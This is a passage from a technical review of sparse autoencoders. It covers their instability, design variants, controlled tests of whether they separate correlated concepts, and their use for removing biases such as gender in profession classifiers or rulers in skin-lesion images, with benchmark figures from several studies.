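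To find the right L0 without knowing the true features, they suggest choosing the one at which the decoder directions overlap least on average. This method picked the correct L0 in the 50-feature model. In Gemma 2 2B, its choice agreed with the L0 at which single latents best detected known concepts. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0. But the features in the toy model were orthogonal, so any overlap between decoder directions was an error. If a network really stores a ruler and a ragged outline along overlapping directions, the L0 with the least overlap may not be the most accurate.

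Setting L0 too low affects a bias concept in much the same way as hedging. The "ruler" latent would include parts of the signs that often occur with rulers, even though those signs have their own latents.

### Disagreement between training runs

Two SAEs trained on the same activations can differ because training starts from random numbers. Even when their directions are fairly similar, they can activate different latents for the same input. Nelson and colleagues matched the latents of such pairs by their decoder directions. For Top-K SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, a small language model, the matched directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.81, but only 40% of the latents active for an input in either SAE were active in both. For DINOv2, the image network described earlier, the figures were 0.84 and 52%.

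Chen and colleagues also found Top-K SAEs less consistent than SAEs trained with a penalty. Their method, which controls how often each latent fires by adjusting its constant c, was more consistent than Top-K too.

Unstable latents don't necessarily mean that information was lost. In experiments described by Shi and colleagues, the stable latents carried most of the signal that mattered for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable latents differed between runs but lay in a smaller space that recurred, so the SAEs may have represented the same information along different axes.

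A "ruler" latent could therefore appear in one run and be missing from the next or mixed with other concepts, so two engineers who each removed a "ruler" latent could remove different things. Training several SAEs would show how much a correction depends on chance, but it wouldn't detect an error they all share, such as hedging caused by a correlation in the data.

### Proposed repairs

Nelson and colleagues tried to make SAEs more stable between runs by penalizing overlap between decoder directions that are active together. In DINOv2, the penalty raised the share of active latents on which two runs agreed from 52% to 59%, but in Pythia-160M it lowered that share from 63% to 53%. These SAEs allowed negative codes, so one latent could represent two opposite concepts. They also tried an encoder that refines its code in several steps. Agreement was almost perfect on artificial data but below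 40% on real activations.

The penalty on overlap is also a risk for bias concepts because it applies to concepts that occur together, which a network may store along overlapping directions. Like forced orthogonality between CAVs, it could push the directions for rulers and ragged outlines away from the ones the network uses.

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, address absorption. They contain nested sets of latents, each of which has to rebuild the activation without the latents outside it. The loss is

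Σ_m β_m (‖h − h′_m‖² + λS_m),

where h′_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents, S_m is their sparsity penalty, and β_m is the weight of that level. In the standard version, all the weights are 1. A general latent in the innermost set can't leave its work to a specific latent outside, because the inner reconstruction would suffer. But the inner sets are themselves narrow SAEs, which makes hedging worse.

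Hedging adds some of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder and absorption subtracts some, so Chanin and colleagues adjusted the weights until the two errors roughly cancelled. In a toy model with one general feature and three equally common specific ones, an inner weight of 0.25 gave nearly perfect latents. When the specific features instead appeared in 2%, 20% and 50% of the samples containing the general one, no single weight worked for all three. In Gemma 2 2B, giving each level about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one reduced splitting and made single latents better at detecting known concepts, compared with both standard SAEs and ordinary Matryoshka SAEs.

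*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) instead constrains the encoder, forcing the dot product of each latent's encoder row and decoder direction to equal 1. Adding a latent's decoder direction to the input then raises that latent's value by 1 before the activation function. The method needs no extra settings. In ordinary ReLU SAEs with about 4,000 latents, roughly 20% of the latents were never active. Aligned training reduced that share to nearly zero, improved reconstruction, and made the decoder directions more similar between runs.

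These improve training, but the constraint doesn't distinguish separate concepts from mixed ones. The correct latents for rulers and ragged outlines satisfy it, since (1, −0.75) · (1, 0) = 1 and (0, 1.25) · (0.6, 0.8) = 1. So does a single merged latent that reads and writes along (0.89, 0.45). In the absorption example, both latents satisfy the constraint for every value of δ, including the one at which the general latent doesn't activate.

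## Do sparse autoencoders keep correlated concepts apart in controlled tests?

In controlled tests, most SAE latents respond mainly to one concept, even when two concepts were correlated in the SAE's training data. But raising a single latent usually changes other concepts too, even in SAEs trained on nearly uncorrelated data. Training on pairs of samples that differ in only one of the correlated concepts helps a lot. Partly suppressing latents also tends to be more precise than switching them off. Most of this evidence comes from small language models, and it leaves open whether an SAE can undo an overlap that a network learned from biased data.

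### Sentences with known concepts

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) used grammar rules to generate 382,459 sentences, each labeled by voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is labeled active, present, positive and science. They then made positive science sentences more common until the correlation between the positive and science labels reached a chosen value. The labels were uncorrelated in the 1,007 test sentences.

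They ran the sentences through two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, and trained several types of SAE on the activations. For comparison, they trained probes, which are linear classifiers and therefore filters in the sense used earlier.

The controlled tests didn't retrain the language models, so the correlation affected only the data that the SAEs and probes learned from, as when someone fits a CAV to unbalanced examples. In a biased skin classifier, by contrast, the network itself learned from the correlated data.

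### Which latents respond to which concepts

For each concept value, such as "science" or "past", Mueller and colleagues picked the latent whose activity correlated most with it in the training sentences. They then measured that correlation on the test sentences. The average over all concepts is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 if every value has a latent that correlates perfectly with it.

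Probes had clearly higher MCCs than SAEs until the training correlation reached 0.9. Mueller and colleagues therefore recommend supervised methods to anyone who already knows which concepts to look for. The probes and SpaDE, the distance-based SAE described earlier, held steady up to a correlation of 0.5 and then got worse. This is expected of a filter on noisy activations. Results were similar when the researchers linked the past tense to the passive voice instead.

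An SAE can have a low MCC because its latents mix concepts or because each concept is spread over many latents. To tell these apart, the researchers trained classifiers to predict the concepts from all the latents and checked which latents mattered for which concept. If P_ij is the share of latent i's importance that goes to concept j, the latent's disentanglement is

D_i = 1 + Σ_j P_ij log P_ij,

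with the logarithm taken to the base of the number of concepts. A latent that matters for only one concept scores 1, and one that matters equally for all four scores 0. With 90% of its importance for sentiment and 10% for domain, a latent would score 0.77.

All types of SAE had high disentanglement, unlike the models' original neurons. But they spread concepts across several latents, which is the feature splitting described earlier. Adding latents to a probe generally helped little after about ten, though with ReLU SAEs the probe was still improving at 50.

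### Changing one latent at a time

If most latents respond to one concept, changing a latent should affect only that concept. To test this, Mueller and colleagues set the best latent for each concept value to five times its highest training activation. Probes in the model's last layer then measured how the log-odds of every concept value changed. If Δ_ij is the change in value j caused by the latent for value i, that latent's selectivity is

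|Δ_ii| / Σ_j |Δ_ij|,

where the sum covers all values of the other concepts. Selectivity can exceed 1. A latent that changed everything equally would score between 0.11 and 0.14, because there are seven to nine other values. A latent that changed tense as strongly as its own concept, and nothing else, would score about 0.5, because "past" and "present" both count.

| Type of SAE | Training correlation | Pythia-70M | Gemma 2 2B |
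|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.67 (0.85) |
| Sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| Sparse shift | 0.9 | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.36 (0.83) |

*Mean selectivity, with the best latent's score in brackets, from Mueller and colleagues.*

With eight other values, the average side effect is 43% as large as the intended effect at a selectivity of 0.29, and 15% as large at a selectivity of 0.84. The best latents were considerably more selective than average, so some concepts are easier to control than others.

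The ReLU results are weak evidence about SAEs as people normally use them, because these SAEs were hardly sparse. About half of their latents were active at once, compared with less than 3% in the Top-K SAEs. The Top-K results are more relevant, and they show better separation between concepts, though it is still far from clean.

Correlation in the SAE's training data doesn't seem to be the main cause of the side effects. Mean selectivity was higher at a correlation of 0.9 than at 0.1 in four of the six comparisons. The language models themselves may have learned overlapping directions for these concepts from ordinary text.

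The strength of the change could also contribute, because five times the highest activation is far outside the range on which the later layers and the probes were trained. The probes were accurate on ordinary sentences and near chance on unrelated concepts, but those results don't show how they respond to such extreme activations. Removing a bias usually means setting a latent to zero, which is a much smaller change and might have smaller side effects.

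### Effects that add up but are not selective

Mueller and colleagues also changed two latents at once. They call two latents disjoint if the joint effect on the log-odds equals the sum of the separate effects. For all the SAEs in the table, the sum predicted the joint effect with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00, whatever the training correlation, but each latent still affected several concepts.

The running example with timestamps and boxes shows how the effects of two latents can add up exactly even though neither latent is selective. Suppose an SAE's timestamp latent writes along (1, 0.4) and its box latent along (0.43, 1), like the contaminated CAVs. Raising the timestamp latent by 1 raises the box readout by 0.4, raising the box latent by 1 raises it by 1, and raising both raises it by 1.4. Even two latents with identical decoder directions would pass this test, because effects always add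 up in a linear system.

The R² therefore shows that the two latents don't interact. Mueller and colleagues also infer that the latents act on separate parts of the activation space, but the example shows that additive effects don't prove this. They do conclude that a lack of interaction doesn't make latents selective. The sparse shift autoencoders were almost guaranteed a high R² because they change the last layer, which the linear probe reads directly. The other SAEs change a middle layer, so their results show that the later layers respond almost linearly. This helps predict the result of several edits, but each edit still needs its own test for side effects. Even latents with separate directions could both influence the same concept in a later layer.

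*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) gives another reason to expect side effects. It mapped how changing single latents altered a model's output, and the effects with a clear structure usually spanned several directions. Latents involved in operations such as copying a word from the prompt had effects that changed with the prompt, so there may be no fixed direction that controls them reliably.

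*Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) reports that changing one well-chosen latent sometimes corrected more answers than changing all the selected latents together. The paper attributes this to interactions between latents. But the same result could occur if the latents' effects add and some push in the wrong direction. The number of corrected answers also need not add up across latents, even if their effects on the log-odds do.

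### Learning from pairs

A sparse shift autoencoder learns from the difference between the activations of two samples. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame". These descriptions differ in three respects and share two, and the shared ones cancel out in the subtraction. The autoencoder is trained to represent each difference with as few latents as possible, without labels for which concepts changed.

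In the toy layer with rulers and ragged outlines, an image with both has the activation (1.6, 0.8) and one with only an outline has (0.6, 0.8). Their difference is (1, 0), exactly the ruler direction, although the two concepts' directions overlap. Joshi and colleagues proved that the method recovers the directions of the changing concepts, up to their order and scale, under these main conditions:

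- concepts add up linearly in the activation;
- no changing concept's direction is a combination of the others, so there can be no more changing concepts than dimensions;
- for any two concepts, some pairs of samples differ in the first but not the second, and some the other way round;
- the changes vary continuously in size, though a weaker condition also suffices.

They tested the method on simple word pairs and on several text datasets, using Gemma 2 2B.

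| Data | Sparse shift | Ordinary SAEs | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two concepts, both may change | 0.89 | 0.80–0.84 | 0.86 |
| Two correlated concepts, one changes | 0.90 | 0.50–0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA (true and false answers) | 0.76 | 0.71–0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.52–0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.57–0.61 | 0.90 |
| Bias in Bios (gender and profession) | 0.82 | 0.57–0.78 | 0.97 |

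*MCC, from Joshi and colleagues. The first two rows use simple word pairs.*

The large advantage in the second row probably comes from the paired texts. The texts in each pair differed in only one of the two correlated concepts, so every difference lay along a single concept's direction. An ordinary SAE isn't told which texts form a pair. On the other text datasets, the advantage was smaller and sometimes within the variation between runs, and probes did better. The result for Bias in Bios varied by 0.21 between runs.

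Joshi and colleagues say that in practice one can pair any two sampled texts, as Mueller and colleagues did. But subtracting randomly chosen samples leaves the correlation between concepts unchanged. With uncorrelated labels, two random sentences from Mueller and colleagues' data differ on average in 2.4 of the four concepts, and also in many individual words, so the differences are not very sparse. This may be why sparse shift autoencoders were less selective on average than Top-K SAEs in that test. For a skin classifier, a more useful pair would be two images of similar melanomas, one with a ruler and one without. Finding such pairs requires the same labels and counterexamples as balancing the data.

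Mueller and colleagues also found that the MCC of sparse shift autoencoders stayed level up to a correlation of 1, "as its theory predicts". But the theory doesn't cover a correlation of 1, because it requires pairs in which one concept changes without the other. The MCC may be too coarse to show the failure, since "science" and "positive" together make up only about 15% of the average.

A high MCC doesn't guarantee accurate steering either. Across the word-pair datasets, methods with a higher MCC generally steered activations more accurately towards the target. But when Joshi and colleagues gave the autoencoder more latents than there were changing concepts, the MCC dropped substantially while steering became more accurate.

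### Separate activation ranges and partial erasure

A latent that responds to two concepts can still distinguish them if it is weakly active for one and strongly active for the other. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues therefore compared the whole distribution of a unit's activations for each concept in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025). Their separability score uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. They averaged it over a language model's neurons or an SAE's latents, for five datasets with labels such as news topics and parts of speech.

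They then tested whether better separation allows more precise erasure. Their method shrinks each activation x to

x′ = (1 − π(x)) x,

where π(x) is the probability that x came from the concept to be erased, if all concepts are equally common. An activation typical only of that concept goes to zero, while one equally typical of two concepts, and of no others, is halved. Rare activations far from the concept's average stay unchanged. The precision of the erasure is the drop in accuracy on the target concept minus the average drop on the other concepts.

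| Labels | Separability | Precision, partial erasure | Precision, switching units off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.34 / 0.60 | 0.22 / 0.30 | 0.12 / 0.00 |
| News topics | 0.37 / 0.71 | 0.35 / 0.60 | 0.10 / 0.60 |
| Emotions | 0.32 / 0.45 | 0.05 / 0.23 | 0.04 / 0.12 |
| DBpedia categories | 0.41 / 0.68 | 0.11 / 0.40 | 0.17 / 0.28 |
| Named entities | 0.31 / 0.62 | 0.08 / 0.51 | 0.13 / 0.38 |

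*Neurons of Gemma 2 2B / latents of an SAE with about 65,000 latents, from Fereidouni and colleagues.*

Partial erasure was more precise in the SAE on all five datasets, and switching units off was more precise there on four. But on four of the five datasets, switching units off lowered the model's confidence in the target concept barely more than its confidence in the others. Across both language models in the study and their SAEs, separability correlated with the precision of partial erasure (0.77) and of switching units off (0.66).

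These correlations pool SAEs with ordinary neurons, so they may partly reflect other differences between the two. The separability score also favours sparse units, because a unit that is active for only one concept gets a score of 1, even if it responds to just a few texts that happen to share a label.

The labels in each dataset are also alternatives to one another, such as sports and business news. Mueller and colleagues' selectivity score leaves out such pairs and counts only effects on other kinds of concept, so both studies can be right. An SAE may make it possible to remove one news topic without affecting the others, but the erasure experiment doesn't test concepts that can occur together, such as a ruler and a ragged outline in the same image. The partial method also needs labelled examples of every concept it should protect, so it gives up one of the SAE's main advantages.

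### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

One objection to the steering test is that Mueller and colleagues chose the wrong latents. They picked those that best detect a concept, but Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that these are rarely the ones that best control it. In Gemma 2 2B, a latent in an early layer responded strongly to the word "primary", but raising it had little useful effect and eventually made the model repeat "school". Raising a latent in a later layer made the model write coherently about hair, although the texts that activated that latent had no apparent connection to hair.

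To find latents of the second kind, Arad and colleagues identify the words that a latent's decoder direction most strongly promotes. They then increase the latent's activation while the model reads a neutral prompt and compute an output score from how much more likely those words become. Latents with high output scores mostly appeared in the last third of the model's layers.

Selecting latents this way improved steering in AxBench, a benchmark that rates whether the text contains the requested concept, reads fluently and follows the instructions. The average rating rose from 0.29 to 0.55 in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and from 0.39 to 0.47 in layer 31. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, but that is relative to the benchmark's original SAE ratings of 0.19 and 0.14, which they had already exceeded without selecting latents. Steering along a difference of means had scored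 0.32 and 0.16 in these layers. However, AxBench pairs each concept with one latent, so discarding a latent seems to discard its concept too. If so, the selected latents were rated only on concepts they can control, while the other methods were rated on all of them.

AxBench also doesn't measure effects on unrelated concepts. Mueller and colleagues measured these effects when they repeated their test with latents chosen by their estimated effect on the output. The intended effects grew much larger, but selectivity fell slightly. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the latents most strongly correlated with a behaviour were not the best set for steering. Latents similar to a probe's direction worked about as well as the most correlated ones, and the paper suggests adding them because one concept may be split among several latents.

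The best latent for annotating a bias may therefore be a poor choice for unlearning it, because annotation requires a latent that detects rulers, while unlearning requires one that controls how rulers affect the diagnosis. Choosing between filters and patterns poses a similar problem for CAVs.

### Artificial sentences, four concepts and small models

Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only four concepts, using sentences much less varied than ordinary text. In principle, this should make the concepts easier to separate, so the side effects are a bad sign for harder settings. But an SAE trained on such narrow data might also learn directions that one trained on ordinary text would avoid. In the detection test, publicly available SAEs trained on large text collections did about as well as the best ones trained on the artificial sentences, but the selectivity scores above come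 only from SAEs trained on the artificial sentences. The tests also used two small language models and no image classifiers.

Later artificial tests used more concepts. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) introduced a benchmark with correlated features, features that are special cases of others, and more features than dimensions. It reproduced several problems seen in language models, including SAEs that reconstruct activations well without finding good latents. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) explains that the benchmark's 16,384 features have randomly chosen directions. Correlated features therefore don't overlap more than unrelated ones, unlike in a network that has learned similar directions for rulers and signs of melanoma.

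SAEs can fail to recover features even when those features are uncorrelated. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained four types of SAE on artificial data with independent features. Three of them explained 71% of the variation in the activations but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. On activations from real language models, baselines with parts frozen at random values matched fully trained SAEs in reconstruction, interpretability, concept detection and editing. An SAE can therefore score well on standard benchmarks even if its directions don't match the concepts in the network.

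## Do sparse autoencoders remove biases with less damage?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can help remove a bias with little loss of accuracy, but in most comparisons a simpler method does about as well. SAEs have done best where labelled examples were scarce. Some of the methods that do the least damage leave much of the bias in place.

### Switching off gender in a profession classifier

The best-known attempt to remove a bias with SAEs is SHIFT, a method from *Sparse Feature Circuits* by Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024). They tested it on Bias in Bios, a collection of short professional biographies. They trained a linear classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. On balanced test data, where gender and profession were unrelated, the classifier was 63% accurate, compared with 93% for one trained on balanced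 data.

SHIFT has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each SAE latent, at many places in the language model, affects the classifier's output, and keep those with the largest effects.
2. Have a person inspect each of these latents and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Switch off the irrelevant ones.
4. If necessary, retrain the classifier with those latents switched off.

Switching off 55 latents raised accuracy to 88.5% overall and to 76% for the combination of profession and gender with the lowest accuracy. Retraining then raised overall accuracy to 93%, the same as training on balanced data.

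No method can separate two concepts using only data in which they always occur together. SHIFT could separate gender from profession because its SAEs were trained on general text, in which the two vary separately, and a person identified which latents were about gender. That person doesn't need to know about the bias beforehand, whereas fitting a CAV requires examples of the bias concept.

However, the task may be too easy to show what SAEs can do. Ten of the 55 latents produce most of the gain, and they come from the SAE directly after the embedding layer, where the model has looked up a vector for each word but hasn't yet combined the words. These latents can therefore respond only to single words, such as "she" or "his".

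| Latents switched off | Accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| All 55 | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| Only the 10 after the embedding layer | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Only the other 45 | 84.0% | 58.5% |

A word filter can match SHIFT on this task without an SAE. After pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" are deleted from the biased training texts, a classifier on layer 1 reaches 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% in the worst group. On layer 4, which SHIFT used, the same deletion gives 86.5%. A ruler in a skin photograph may be about as easy to isolate as a pronoun, but a bias such as brighter lighting has no obvious part to delete.

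Later work on the same dataset shares this weakness. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) replaced the general SAE in SHIFT with one specialized for rare concepts, and accuracy rose from 88.5% to 90.2% and worst-group accuracy from 76.0% to 88.5%. But the new version used labelled, balanced data to choose its latents. The general SAE's figures match those of the original SHIFT, where a person chose the latents, so part of the gain may come from how the latents were chosen rather than from the SAE. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports roughly the same accuracy as SHIFT with fewer latents and much less computing time.

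### A score for removing spurious correlations

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned SHIFT into an automatic test for SAEs, now called spurious correlation removal. Its score is

(A_ablated − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base),

where A_base is the biased classifier's accuracy on balanced data, A_ablated is its accuracy after the bias latents have been switched off, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data. With the figures from SHIFT before retraining, the score is (88.5 − 63) / (93 − 63) = 0.85. A score of 0 means no improvement, and a negative one means that the removal did more harm than good. A low score can mean either that the bias is still there or that the removal damaged the evidence for the profession.

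In the original tests, a language model judged the latents instead of a human. Its judgement mattered less than one might expect, since scores with and without it had a correlation of 0.81. The SAEs also reached 85% of their final score, on average, in the first tenth of training. Perhaps the latents that raise the score are easy to learn, as latents for gendered words would be.

The benchmark suite *SAEBench* (2025) includes the score. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, the standard version switches off ten latents, doesn't retrain the classifier, and uses two datasets. The second dataset, Amazon reviews, links a review's sentiment to the type of product.

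Recent scores are far below 0.85. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, trained three types of SAE on eight layers of four language models, the largest with 4 billion parameters. Top-K SAEs scored between 0.14 and 0.27, and JumpReLU SAEs, which switch off any latent below a threshold, scored between 0.15 and 0.29. Their own design, AbsTopK, scored between 0.18 and 0.35, the highest of the three in every layer. If the biased and balanced classifiers were 63% and 93% accurate, as in SHIFT, a score of 0.35 would mean an accuracy of 73.5%. SHIFT probably did better in part because it used SAEs at many places in the model and switched off more latents.

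AbsTopK allows negative codes, so a single latent can represent both "male" and "female". Zhu and colleagues attribute AbsTopK's higher scores to this. But negative codes could raise the scores even if the concepts are no better separated, because the test switches off a fixed number of latents, and an ordinary SAE needs two latents to represent a pair that AbsTopK can represent with one.

Brzozowski and Chung used the score to test aligned training, their constraint on the encoder, in SAEs with about 65,000 latents. Aligned training helped at every level of sparsity in Pythia-160M. In Gemma 2 2B, ordinary training was slightly better when up to about 110 latents were active at once, and aligned training was better above that. An SAE with more active latents is less selective, so the Gemma results suggest that alignment helps more when an SAE is less selective, although Brzozowski and Chung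 take them as a sign of the opposite.

### SwordBench

*SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison for images. It tests 16 ways to compute a CAV, seven of which use an SAE, on three vision encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2). An encoder turns an image into a single vector, which a small classifier then uses for a task. The benchmark removes a concept by projecting the vector along the concept's CAV.

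Four of its measures bear on entanglement:

- Maximum cosine is the highest cosine between a concept's CAV and that of any other concept. Vectors that point in opposite directions count as different.
- Cross-concept robustness is the share of a CAV's AUROC that remains after the removal of whichever other concept hurts it most.
- Collateral damage is the change in the classifier's accuracy on images that don't contain the removed concept.
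- Steering disparity is the share of the accuracy lost to an added concept that is still missing after its removal. It is 0 if the removal restores the original accuracy and 1 if it achieves nothing.

In CelebA, the task was to tell men from women, and the CAVs represented the other 39 attributes. Only four bias concepts had enough examples in the ISIC skin photographs. The results below are for DINOv2.

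| Method | CelebA: cosine | CelebA: robustness | CelebA: damage | ISIC: cosine | ISIC: damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 0.17 | 0.97 | 0.02 ± 0.02 | 0.07 | 1.55 ± 2.26 |
| Logistic regression | 0.30 | 0.93 | 0.35 ± 0.46 | 0.09 | 2.30 ± 2.75 |
| Logistic regression through an SAE | 0.45 | 0.87 | 0.71 ± 0.84 | 0.12 | 2.86 ± 2.80 |
| Filtered SAE latents | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.42 ± 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.72 ± 2.03 |
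| Difference in means | 0.82 | 0.82 | 15.3 ± 4.8 | 0.50 | 9.02 ± 6.67 |
| Difference in means through an SAE | 0.84 | 0.81 | 16.2 ± 5.0 | 0.50 | 9.52 ± 10.6 |
| SAE-AurA | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.01 ± 0.01 | 0.98 | 1.23 ± 1.47 |

*Averages over concepts, from Zaigrajew and colleagues. Damage is in percentage points, with a margin of two standard errors.*

The difference in means does great damage on CelebA, as expected when attributes such as mustaches and makeup occur mostly with one gender. Computing it through an SAE doesn't help, and a short calculation shows why. The method averages the SAE's codes with and without the concept, subtracts one average from the other, and decodes the result. Because the decoder is linear, this gives

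D(z̄₊ − z̄₋) = h̄′₊ − h̄′₋,

where D is the matrix of decoder directions, z̄₊ and z̄₋ are the average codes with and without the concept, and h̄′₊ and h̄′₋ are the matching average reconstructions. The result is an ordinary difference in means of the reconstructed vectors. If the SAE reconstructs those averages well, it returns nearly the vector one would have had without it, including the contributions of co-occurring concepts.

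Filtering the latents greatly reduces the damage, to 0.42 points. This method selects the 16 latents that best predict the concept, fits a classifier to those alone, and adds up their encoder rows, weighted by the classifier's coefficients. The resulting vector is a filter rather than a pattern, so it should be compared with the other filters. Logistic regression without an SAE does about as well, with a damage of 0.35 points, and the support vector machine (SVM) does better. Most of the advantage over the difference in means therefore seems to come from using a classifier.

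On ISIC, filtered latents do less damage than the SVM, but the difference is smaller than the margins of error, and four concepts are too few to rank the two methods. Zaigrajew and colleagues conclude that SAE methods need strict filtering to be useful, and that in simpler settings they require extra training without any benefit.

### Low damage without much removal

Low collateral damage doesn't show that a method removed the bias, because an edit that changes nothing also causes no damage. SAE-AurA, which weights each latent by how well that latent alone detects the concept, has the lowest damage of any method on CelebA. But its maximum cosine is 1.00, so its vectors for different attributes are nearly identical. It can't remove "necktie", for example, and keep "blond hair". Its average AUROC falls from 0.81 to about 0.50, which is chance level, when the benchmark removes the other concept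 that lowers it most.

Weak removal may also partly explain why the SVM does so little damage. In the earlier timestamp example, projection along a filter removed only half of the timestamp signal. CelebA has no pairs of images that differ in only one attribute, so Zaigrajew and colleagues measured removal on other data, where they could add a watermark to a clean image. SigLIP recognizes text in images, and its classifier makes mistakes when the word "husky" is written over a picture of a cat.

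| Method | "Husky" on cats | "Church" on goldfish |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| Filtered SAE latents | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Difference in means | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Difference in means through an SAE | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| LAT | 0.04 | 0.15 |

*Steering disparity in SigLIP, from Zaigrajew and colleagues; lower is better.*

Here the order is nearly reversed. LAT, which takes the main direction of variation among differences between pairs of images, does best. The difference in means restores most of the lost accuracy, while filtered SAE latents restore only about a third. The CAVs came from pairs that differed only in the watermark, so the difference in means had no co-occurring concepts to pick up, and its collateral damage was at most 0.08 points. This fits the earlier advice to remove biases with patterns when the examples allow it.

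For images with added noise or blur, nearly every method scored between 0.8 and 1.1, although most of the CAVs detected the distortion perfectly. Blur destroys detail that editing the vector cannot restore, so this failure is weak evidence about entanglement.

SwordBench also doesn't test the SAE's main potential advantage, because it reduces every method to a single vector and projects along it. An SAE can instead use its encoder to detect a concept and its decoder to subtract it. In the toy layer, this removed the signal for a ruler without weakening the signal for a ragged outline.

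### Removing a bias from CLIP without labels

*Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Yalavarthi, Ratha and Govindaraju, 2026) presents DIAL, a method that uses an SAE to correct bias in CLIP models. These models can classify an image by comparing its vector with the vectors of captions such as "a photo of a celebrity with blonde hair". DIAL needs only a description of the bias, such as "male" and "female".

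DIAL first selects images that the model may have misclassified because of the bias. It treats the model's own predictions as labels and picks images that lie far from the centre of their class or whose labels differ from those of their neighbours. It then scores each latent for the bias. The score is the difference in the latent's average activity between images that the model classifies as male and the rest, multiplied by the cosine between the latent's decoder direction and the text vector for "male". Finally, it projects the selected images' vectors away from the space spanned by the decoder directions of the highest-scoring latents. A variant, DIAL+, identifies the bias automatically by looking for latents whose removal often changes the predictions for the selected images.

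DIAL was compared with other methods that need no labels and with TIE, which shifts image vectors along a direction computed from text. The version of TIE in this comparison uses bias labels and additional data.

| Dataset | No correction | Best other label-free method | TIE | DIAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 81.2 / 73.4 | 81.4 / 77.7 | 86.2 / 84.6 | 86.9 / 85.2 |
| Waterbirds | 83.7 / 31.9 | 87.7 / 64.2 | 84.1 / 78.8 | 82.6 / 68.7 |
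| FMOW (satellite images) | 26.0 / 18.1 | 26.1 / 19.5 | 26.6 / 20.2 | 26.1 / 19.9 |
| ISIC | 70.2 / 42.2 | 53.1 / 41.4 | 69.9 / 65.9 | 70.7 / 68.4 |
| COVID-19 X-rays | 61.8 / 44.8 | 51.7 / 44.8 | 62.5 / 52.2 | 61.1 / 48.3 |

*Average / worst-group accuracy in percent, from Yalavarthi and colleagues. CelebA and Waterbirds use the larger of two CLIP models.*

On ISIC, worst-group accuracy rose by 26 points with no loss in average accuracy, which is impressive. The gain on the X-rays, from 44.8% to 48.3%, could come from a single image, since 13 and 14 correct answers out of 29 give those percentages. DIAL beats TIE's worst-group accuracy on two of the five datasets. That is a good result for a method that uses no labels, but it doesn't show that the SAE's directions are better than a direction from text, because DIAL and TIE also differ in which images they correct.

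DIAL was weaker on Waterbirds, where its worst-group accuracy with the smaller CLIP model was 52.8%, compared with 60.3% for Ideal Words, another label-free method. Yalavarthi and colleagues suspect that land and water backgrounds are too varied for a short description to capture.

They also tried switching the latents off instead of projecting, and found projection much more effective. They attribute this to other latents that still carry the bias but that DIAL hasn't identified. Projection, they say, removes the part of those latents that lies along the same directions. They add that it can also affect valid features close to the spurious ones. So projection, though more effective, gives up the protection that an SAE could offer overlapping concepts.

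### Muting latents with a few labelled images

In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026) train an SAE on the second-to-last layer of an image classifier. They use a few labelled images to compute how strongly each latent's activity correlates with the presence of the bias. They then switch off the 1% of latents with the highest correlations by setting them to zero, rebuild the activation and pass it to the unchanged final layer.

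In their version of ISIC, bandages appear in half of the benign images but only 0.5% of the malignant ones. The worst group is malignant lesions with a bandage, a group that the band-aid tests described earlier left out. They compared muting with Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), which retrains the last layer on balanced data, and SUBG, which trains on equal-sized samples from each group.

| Network and data | No correction | Muted latents | DFR | SUBG |
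|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ISIC | 33.5 | 74.9 / 74.8 | 20.6 / 73.0 | 27.7 / 58.1 |
| AlexNet, ISIC | 38.6 | 52.8 / 58.9 | 47.0 / 66.1 | 45.2 / 66.5 |
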